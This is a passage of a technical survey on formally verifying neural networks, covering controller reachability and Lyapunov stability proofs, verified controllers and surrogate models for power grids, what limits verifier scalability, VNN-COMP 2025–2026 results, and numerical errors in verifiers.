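| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | All four, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 of 64 | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | CROWN-Reach in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | All four, in 2 to 33 s |
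| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | CORA in 227 s, for a smaller initial set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | None |

A system with fewer state variables can be harder to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable drone, but it verified the four-variable cart only with each initial range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times, while the drone's acts 50 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the bounds looser. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) cites a similar result for image-based controllers, where a higher frequency gave a smaller area of guaranteed safety, although faster control usually performs better.

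Spacecraft docking has linear plant equations, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to its nonlinear speed limit, which falls as the craft approaches its target. The margin is also small. At the fastest and closest starting point, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% makes the proof fail. JuliaReach did verify the controller when the range of starting velocities was halved.

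*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools in the previous round. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since then. The main improvement in 2026 was JuliaReach's speed. For example, its time on a double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes.

### Proving that every step goes downhill

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period. A Lyapunov function can prove that a system returns to its equilibrium from any state in a region, and the verifier has to examine only a single step. The function V resembles an energy: it is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The decrease condition is

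V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₜ),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about 0.5% of its initial value in 50 steps. The verifier checks the condition for all states in the region at once. It does not feed the bounds from one step into the next, so overestimates cannot accumulate.

The choice of region matters because a trajectory can leave the region while V is falling. Suppose the state turns by 45 degrees and shrinks by 10% at each step, and let V = x₁² + x₂². V then falls by 19% per step everywhere. But from the corner (1, 1) of a box with both variables between −1 and 1, the state moves to (0, 1.27), outside the box. A verifier that has checked only the box has proved nothing about the trajectory after it leaves.

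Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, handle this with a single query over a box B. For every state x in B, the verifier must prove that

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state is in B and satisfies the decrease condition.

The certified region is the part of B where V is below ρ. A state that starts there stays in B at the next step and has a lower V, so it remains in the certified region, and the same holds at every later step. α,β-CROWN can handle this form of the stability proof by branch-and-bound on B.

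Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then kept only the largest region of the form V < ρ that fitted inside it. In the example, that region is the circle V < 1. The new query allows ρ = 1.23, which makes the certified region about 14% larger. The new query also made verification possible for a drone moving in a vertical plane. When Yang and colleagues required V to decrease throughout the box, an attack always found violations during training.

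The condition is hardest to prove near the equilibrium, where both sides approach zero and leave no margin. Yang and colleagues make the verifier split preferentially at that point. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead let the condition fail by up to 10⁻⁶ in one example. With κ = 0.1, this proves only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵. That is probably sufficient in practice, but it does not prove convergence to the equilibrium.

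A grid also faces constant disturbances, because demand and wind power keep changing. Li, Zhong and colleagues give a version of the condition in which a disturbance can raise V by at most ν at each step. If V is at most ρ now, it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν after the next step, so it stays at or below ρ whenever ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the system can tolerate an increase of up to 0.05 per step. The disturbances become additional inputs to the query, which makes the search larger.

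### Small networks, long proofs

Yang and colleagues trained controllers together with their Lyapunov functions, using fast attacks to find violations during training and α,β-CROWN to verify the results afterwards. In two of the tests, the controller received only some measurements, so a second network, called an observer, estimated the state. The estimation errors were additional variables.

| System | Variables | Controller's hidden layers | Verification time |
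|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 of 8 neurons | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 4 of 8 | 39 s |
| Pendulum with an observer | 4 | 3 of 8 | 94 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 2 of 8 | 1.1 hours |
| Drone with a lidar sensor and an observer | 8 | 2 of 8 | 8.9 hours |

The last controller and its observer together have only 32 hidden neurons, far fewer than the image classifiers that α,β-CROWN can verify. The proof takes so long because the verifier splits the state space into boxes, whose number multiplies with each extra variable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of dimensions is still moderate. A grid with ten generators has 20 state variables even if each generator contributes only an angle and a speed.

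α,β-CROWN was still faster than a verifier based on mixed-integer programming on the larger of the existing models that Yang and colleagues tested. It took 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a six-variable aircraft. They also found that the older verifier's code had skipped part of the region. It was meant to exclude only a small box around the equilibrium, where every variable is below 0.1 in size. Instead, it excluded every state in which any variable was that small, which is almost half of the six-dimensional box. After its developers corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not use it to train that model successfully. A proof is only as good as the program that sets up the query, and this error survived until another group read the code.

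### Verified controllers in power systems

Few published studies apply a verifier to a neural controller for power equipment, and the clearest example involves a very small system. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) studies a DC-DC converter, which changes direct current from one voltage to another. The converter has two state variables, a current and a voltage, and one control input.

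One way to show that a neural controller is stable is to compare it with a model predictive controller that is already known to be stable but takes too long to run. The predictive controller solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan the next actions. Both controllers have exact mixed-integer encodings, so solving a MILP gives the largest difference between their outputs. Some predictive controllers are designed to remain stable despite a limited disturbance. If such a controller tolerates errors of up to 0.05 in its command, and solving the MILP proves that the network's output never differs from it by more than 0.03, the network is stable too.

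That test can reject a stable network because it treats the difference as always acting in the worst direction. Schwan and colleagues therefore also derive a direct condition for stability, which requires solving a mixed-integer quadratic program. In their experiments, this condition certified more networks than an earlier MILP method but took longer to check.

Converters can also require very frequent control actions, which makes reachability proofs longer. Schwan and colleagues note that controllers in robotics and power electronics may act every few milliseconds or even microseconds. At one action per millisecond, a reachability proof covering one second needs 1,000 steps, twice as many as in the cart benchmark. A Lyapunov proof or a comparison with a stable baseline avoids this step-by-step analysis.

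Other researchers use a neural network as the Lyapunov function for a grid. *Transient Stability Assessment of Networked Microgrids Using Neural Lyapunov Methods* (2020) trains a network with one hidden layer by penalising violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. *Distributed Learning of Neural Lyapunov Functions for Large-Scale Networked Dissipative Systems* (2022) tests distributed training on groups of three and four microgrids and on a standard 123-node distribution grid. A trained network certifies stability only after a check that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the region.

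That check limits the size of the grid. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains one energy function to work on many grid layouts. It uses formal verification for the small grids but only empirical tests for the medium-sized ones, because the computation needed for verification rises steeply with size. The paper argues that enough successes of both kinds make a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized grids almost certain, which gives reasonable grounds for confidence but is not a proof.

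### Controllers that are stable by design

A designer can avoid the search by restricting the network so that every possible set of weights gives a stable controller. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) does this for controllers that adjust reactive power in a distribution grid. It describes the voltage deviations by

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ − X uₜ,

where the matrix X describes how strongly reactive power at each bus affects the voltages, and uₜ is the controllers' action.

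For a single bus, it is easy to derive a sufficient condition. If the controller's action is s times the deviation, the next deviation is (1 − Xs)v, which is smaller than v in size whenever s is between 0 and 2/X. With X = 0.5, s must be between 0 and 4. A small network that meets this condition is

u = a·max(v, 0) − b·max(−v, 0),

with a and b both between 0 and 4. Training can choose any values in that range, for instance to react more strongly to high voltages than to low ones, and the controller remains stable without any verification.

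In a grid with many buses, each controller affects its neighbours' voltages. Earlier designs required the controller at every bus to be monotone, meaning its action never decreases as the voltage at that bus rises. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) shows that the controllers need only satisfy a monotonicity condition jointly, which leaves more freedom to use information from other buses. It enforces the condition with input-convex networks, the type that Christianson and colleagues used for contingency screening, and tests the controllers on a model of the University of California, San Diego microgrid using campus data. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) also relies on the structure of its controllers, which respond to both the current error and its accumulated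 sum.

These methods don't require a search that grows with the number of neurons, so they suit large networks better than branch-and-bound. But they exclude some stable controllers, and their guarantee depends on the grid model. In the single-bus example, a controller with s = 3 is stable if X = 0.5, because the deviation halves in size at each step. If switching a line raises X to 1, the deviation doubles in size at each step under the same controller. The designer therefore has to choose limits that hold for every grid layout the controller will operate in.

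### Neural models of grid dynamics

A neural network can also replace the simulation of a system's differential equations. To certify it, one needs a bound on how far its predicted trajectory can be from the true one. One standard approach measures how badly the prediction breaks the equations. If the error in the predicted rate of change is at most δ, and the true rate of change varies by at most L times any change in the state, then a prediction with the correct starting point has an error of at most

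δ(e^(Lt) − 1)/L

after time t. With δ = 0.001 and L = 2 per second, this is 0.003 after one second but 11 after five. The exponential is a worst case, and a well-damped system may have much smaller errors, but the formula shows why such certificates tend to be useful only over short periods.

In *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) derive a rigorous error bound for neural network solutions of ordinary differential equations and demonstrate it on two toy problems. In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) use interval arithmetic to compute upper and lower bounds that enclose the true solution. Neither paper includes a power grid example.

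Stiasny and colleagues' model of the North Sea Wind Power Hub, a proposed offshore system, is much larger and more realistic than these examples. It has 164 differential state variables and represents five wind turbines, two converters that send the power ashore and a synchronous condenser, a rotating machine that supports the voltage. They train a ReLU network that takes the turbines' power settings and the control parameters and predicts the lowest damping ratio that would result from losing any one turbine. The damping ratio measures how quickly oscillations die out. An acceptable minimum might be 3%, at which an oscillation loses about 17% of its amplitude in each cycle.

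The network has an exact MILP encoding, but a verifier would also have to compare the network's prediction with the true damping ratio. To calculate that ratio for just one combination of settings, the researchers must solve the power flow for each turbine loss, linearise the full model around each solution and find the damping of the resulting oscillations. Stiasny and colleagues judge this calculation too intractable for global worst-case guarantees.

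One method uses the MILP to choose training data. The MILP finds the largest box around each reference point in which the network's prediction stays outside the critical range near the stability limit. The method discards random samples that fall inside these boxes, calculates the true damping ratio for a selection of the rest and adds those points to the training set. This concentrates the slow calculations where the network predicts a damping ratio in the critical range or where no box has ruled that out. However, if the network wrongly predicts good damping throughout a box, the method discards the samples that would have revealed the error.

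## What limits the size of model that can be verified

In the earlier sections, larger networks were not always harder to verify. A drone controller with a few dozen neurons took hours, while an image classifier with more than 100,000 neurons took seconds. The table compares nine cases.

| Case | Hidden neurons | Inputs | Input domain | Property | Answer | Time | Solver and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
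| Residual image classifier (Tjeng and colleagues) | 107,496 (1,906 unstable) | 3,072 | Each pixel ±3% | Same label | Exact for 99.7% of images | 15 s on average | Gurobi, 8 CPUs |
| One-layer digit classifier (Tjeng and colleagues) | 500 (298 unstable) | 784 | Each pixel ±10% | Same label | Exact for 84% of images | 312 s on average | Gurobi, 8 CPUs |
| 162-bus security classifier (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis) | 400 | 17 | Up to 65.5% of each range | Distance to the nearest "safe" label | Exact | 22 s | Gurobi, laptop |
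| 118-bus DC dispatch (Venzke, Qu and colleagues) | 150 | 99 | Each load 60–100% | Worst distance and excess cost | Exact | 26 min | MILP solver, laptop |
| 300-bus DC dispatch (Venzke, Qu and colleagues) | 150 | All loads | Each load 60–100% | Worst distance and excess cost | Unfinished | Over 3 hours | MILP solver, laptop |
| 300-bus DC dispatch (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis) | 1,000 | All loads | Each load ±25% | No generator above 120% of its limit | Yes or no | 18 s | α,β-CROWN, A100 GPU |
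| 200-bus AC model (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis) | 100 | 399 | Voltages within limits, loads ±50% | Largest error in one output | Bound | 33 min on average | Semidefinite solver |
| 793-bus AC dispatch (Giraud and colleagues) | 750 | All loads | Each load 60–100% | Largest violation of each limit | Bound | Up to 5 min per search | α,β-CROWN |
| Drone controller and observer (Yang and colleagues) | 32 | 8 | Box of states | Stability | Yes or no | 8.9 hours | α,β-CROWN |

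### What makes a query hard

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide than the total. A program called Relusplitter, which supplies one of the benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues, isolates its effect. It rewrites a network so that the new version computes the same function with more unstable neurons, and the same property then becomes harder to verify. One way to do this is to use the identity

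z − t = max(z − t, 0) − max(t − z, 0).

If z lies between 1 and 3, a ReLU that receives z is always active. With t = 2, the two ReLUs on the right are both unstable, although together they only compute z − 2.

The 300-bus dispatch query was harder than the residual image classifier, even though the dispatch networks had only about 65 unstable neurons (those whose state was not fixed in advance), compared with 1,906 in the classifier. The number of unstable neurons therefore can't explain the difference in difficulty.

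The size of model that can be verified depends partly on the width of the input domain. The error of the triangle relaxation grows with the range of a neuron's input, so an unstable neuron adds little error in a small box around one image but can add a lot over a power system's whole load range. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a 300-bus grid, a query that had taken seven minutes did not finish in six hours when they widened only the load range.

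For an image, the solver can stop once its bound rules out every wrong label, but to find the worst distance from the optimal dispatch, it must close the optimality gap. The dispatch query also contains an inner optimisation problem, which adds far more binary variables than the neural network does.

The number of inputs matters most when the verifier splits the input domain, as it did for a drone controller in the 2026 competition. The controller had six inputs and only 275 weights, but just two of the 13 tools proved any of its stability properties. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. Some of those properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved 15 of the classifier's properties and none of the controller's.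 The classifier had longer time limits, averaging 20 minutes per query, compared with less than half a minute for the controller.

Nonlinear operations other than the ReLU also make verification harder. The competition includes two small vision transformers, which multiply values computed from different parts of an image, much as the AC equations multiply voltages. They have at most 76,000 weights, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties within the 100-second limit. The benchmark deliberately excludes images that an attack or simple bound propagation could settle, so the remaining queries are hard.

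For similar reasons, the number of buses is a poor measure of difficulty. Under the DC equations, an extra bus mostly adds linear equations, which a solver handles easily. Difficulty depends more on how many loads vary and how far, how many limits the query compares, and whether it includes line outages or an inner optimisation problem. α,β-CROWN finished its DC proof for a 300-bus system in seconds, while Gurobi could not bound the AC line flows for a 39-bus system.

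### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual verification competition compares tools on the same queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and the limits should total no more than six hours per benchmark. The organisers run the tools on cloud machines of equal cost and give no extra points for finishing early.

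Participants vote on the benchmarks, and those chosen by at least half of them form the regular track. The rest form the extended track.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks, regular and extended | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Queries in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Solved by the winner, α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Solved by the runner-up | NeuralSAT, 2,437 (90%) | Vibecheck, 3,108 (92%) |
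| AC-OPF queries solved by α,β-CROWN | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |

In 2026, Vibecheck came second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, fourth. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, MILP and a GPU branch-and-bound search.

One benchmark, on sentence classification, raises the overall shares somewhat. Its networks have only 128 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of its queries in both years. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share was 92% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. The set of benchmarks also changed, so the small drop doesn't mean that the tool got worse. On the AC-OPF benchmark in 2026, it solved 68 queries, proving 62 properties and finding counterexamples to six.

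SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much branching adds. It runs an attack and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It solved 46% of the regular queries in 2026, but only 17 of the 69 AC-OPF queries.

Competitors also tune their tools for each benchmark, which an engineer at a utility might not be able to do. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) instead ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per network. The tests took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year. On colour photographs, the GPU verifiers between them solved 2,364 of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks, while the CPU verifiers solved 972. But for digit classifiers with two smooth activation functions, the CPU verifiers solved 1,137 of 1,200 queries and the GPU verifiers solved 626. König concludes that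 the leading tools complement one another, so it makes sense to try a second verifier when the first times out.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Many fast verifiers use the triangle relaxation or something looser, so more computation can't make their bounds tighter than the triangle relaxation's. Salman and colleagues (2019) call this the convex relaxation barrier. They spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the relaxation as well as possible, and the results were not much better than those of existing fast methods.

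The two-neuron example from the earlier sections, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂, shows where the barrier comes from. The true maximum of f = y₂ − y₁ is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2, and Anderson and colleagues' inequalities give 1.5.

No convex relaxation that treats the two neurons separately can give an upper bound on f below 1.5. A convex relaxation that contains two points must also contain their midpoint. Neuron 2 outputs 3 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the opposite corner, so its relaxation must allow 1.5 at the centre of the box. The relaxation of neuron 1 must allow its true output at the centre, which is 0. Together these values give f = 1.5. The error arises because this combines an average of the corners for neuron 2 with the true centre output for neuron 1. Neuron 1 outputs 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the opposite corner, so averaging the corners for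 both neurons would give y₁ = 1 and f = 0.5.

A constraint that links the neurons removes this error. Since z₂ = z₁ + x₁, y₂ can exceed y₁ by at most max(x₁, 0), which is never more than (x₁ + 1)/2. Therefore

y₂ ≤ y₁ + (x₁ + 1)/2,

and f is at most 1, which is exact. MN-BaB, one of the GPU verifiers that König tested, uses such multi-neuron constraints within branch-and-bound. A verifier has to choose them carefully, because a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has almost 500,000 pairs.

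Splitting a neuron also overcomes the barrier, because the relaxation then applies to each branch separately. The barrier limits how tight the bound can be on a single branch, but it does not limit the search as a whole.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

An engineer can also train the network to have fewer unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues add a term to the training loss for each neuron,

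−tanh(1 + l·u),

where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input. If the bounds are −2 and 3, their product is −6 and the term is close to +1, its worst value. If they are 1 and 3, the product is positive and the term is close to −1. Training therefore favours neurons whose two bounds have the same sign, which are the stable ones. On digit classifiers with a small ε, this costs only a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy. The cost can be higher on harder tasks, because a stable neuron is linear over the whole domain and the network has less freedom to bend its output.

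A 2026 competition benchmark shows how large the trade-off can be for networks trained with certified bounds. Its creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives three of the results for CIFAR-10.

| Network | ε | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
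| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The network trained for ε = 8/255 had the fewest timeouts, although each query covered a box four times as wide. This is partly because it misclassified more images, and those need no proof. But even among correctly classified images, its timeout rate was about 2%, compared with 8% for the standard network at 2/255. Its accuracy was 26 percentage points lower.

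The wider network was more accurate than the standard one at 2/255, but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images. The wider network may be just as robust, since the verifier timed out on more than enough images to account for the difference.

A wide operating range creates a similar problem for a grid. The output of a dispatch network has to change slope where a generator or line reaches its limit, so some neurons must switch state within the load range. Training can remove unnecessary switching neurons, but without any, the network would be a single linear function over that range.

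### Errors in the verifier and its arithmetic

A verifier's answer that a property holds can't be checked simply, as a counterexample can, and is sometimes wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 synthetic properties, all false, whose counterexamples are hard for ordinary attacks to find. CORA reported 18 of them as true, and NeuralSAT reported 12 as true.

These answers at first earned points, probably because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not when replayed on another. When they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the number of wrong answers rose by 18 for CORA and 12 for NeuralSAT.

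A tool can score well without proving anything. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer calls its "true" answers unsound. It came second on the 2025 AC-OPF benchmark and was credited with proving 54 properties, because no other tool produced a counterexample to any of them. Those properties may well be true, but the score is not evidence that SobolBox proved them.

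The optimisation solver inside a verifier can also cause errors. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the verifier Marabou passed queries about vision transformers to Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where the researchers expected one.

Solvers work to tolerances, and large constants in a formulation can magnify the resulting errors. For example, a solver may accept 0.00001 as zero for a 0/1 variable a. The constraint μ ≤ 100,000·a then lets μ reach 1 when it should be zero. Tight bounds on the neurons therefore make a proof more reliable as well as faster. The simplest protection is to prove the property with a margin larger than any plausible numerical error. A verifier can also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it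 accounts for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU.

For stronger protection, the verifier can write out a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks. For the two-neuron example, the proof would list the two branches for neuron 2 and how to obtain the bound in each. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and recalculates each bound, so the check doesn't rely on the GPU or solver that found the bounds being correct. Bound propagation suits this well, because any slopes and multipliers in the allowed ranges give a valid bound. The checker can round them to short fractions and repeat the calculation in exact arithmetic, provided the bound has some slack. But the proof can be large, since a search with 200,000 branches may need a set of multipliers for each branch it closes.

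The competition doesn't yet require such proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal, as research on generating proofs grows. A proof checker also can't detect that someone has written down the wrong property, so the stability code that skipped almost half of its region would have passed.

### Changes to the grid and unusual inputs

A certificate for line flows holds only for the grid layout in the query. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 80 MW, share 100 MW. Each carries 50 MW, which leaves a margin of 30 MW. If one line is out of service, the other carries all 100 MW and is overloaded, although the neural network's prediction hasn't changed.

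An operator can repeat the verification for each grid layout. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so covering the intact grid and every single-line outage would take 187 runs. Venzke, Qu and colleagues' violation problems took 1.4 minutes each on average, and at that rate the 187 runs would take a little over four hours. The bounds on the neurons carry over between runs because the neural network stays the same. But covering every pair of outages would take more than 17,000 further runs, or about 17 days. Retraining the network also invalidates the certificate, so an operator who retrains often needs a verifier that finishes quickly.

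Inputs outside the domain are easier to handle. If the certificate covers loads between 60% and 100% of their maximum, a program can compare each load with those limits and switch to a conventional solver if any load is outside them. To allow for measurement errors of up to 2% of the maximum, the program should accept only readings between 62% and 98%.

### Exact values or fast bounds

An exact answer is most useful when the operator needs a number. For Giraud and colleagues' 118-bus voltage network, the worst violation of a generator's active power limit is between 148 and 232 MW. An operator holding reserve capacity to cover it would have to plan for 232 MW, although the true figure could be up to 84 MW lower. An exact method also shows whether a proof failed because the neural network violates the property or because the relaxation was too loose.

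Fast bounds are often enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If a line's limit is 100 MW and the proved bound is 90 MW, the operator doesn't need to know whether the true maximum is 89 or 70 MW. These bounds are also valid whenever the calculation stops, and they are quick enough to compute during training.

The leading verifiers combine both approaches. α,β-CROWN still uses MILP for smaller networks and needs a Gurobi licence for some competition benchmarks. For a large grid, it seems sensible to start with an attack and fast bounds, then branch on any properties still undecided. An exact search for the worst value is worth the extra time only if that value would change a decision.

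### Use by grid operators

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis presented verification as a way to build the trust that operators lacked in neural networks. They described the difficulty of predicting a network's behaviour as a major barrier to its use. The grid studies in the earlier sections include no example of an operator relying on a verified network in its control room. These studies are experiments on standard test systems or on models of real grids, and they are weak evidence about what utilities do internally, because an operator could adopt a verified network without publishing anything about it.
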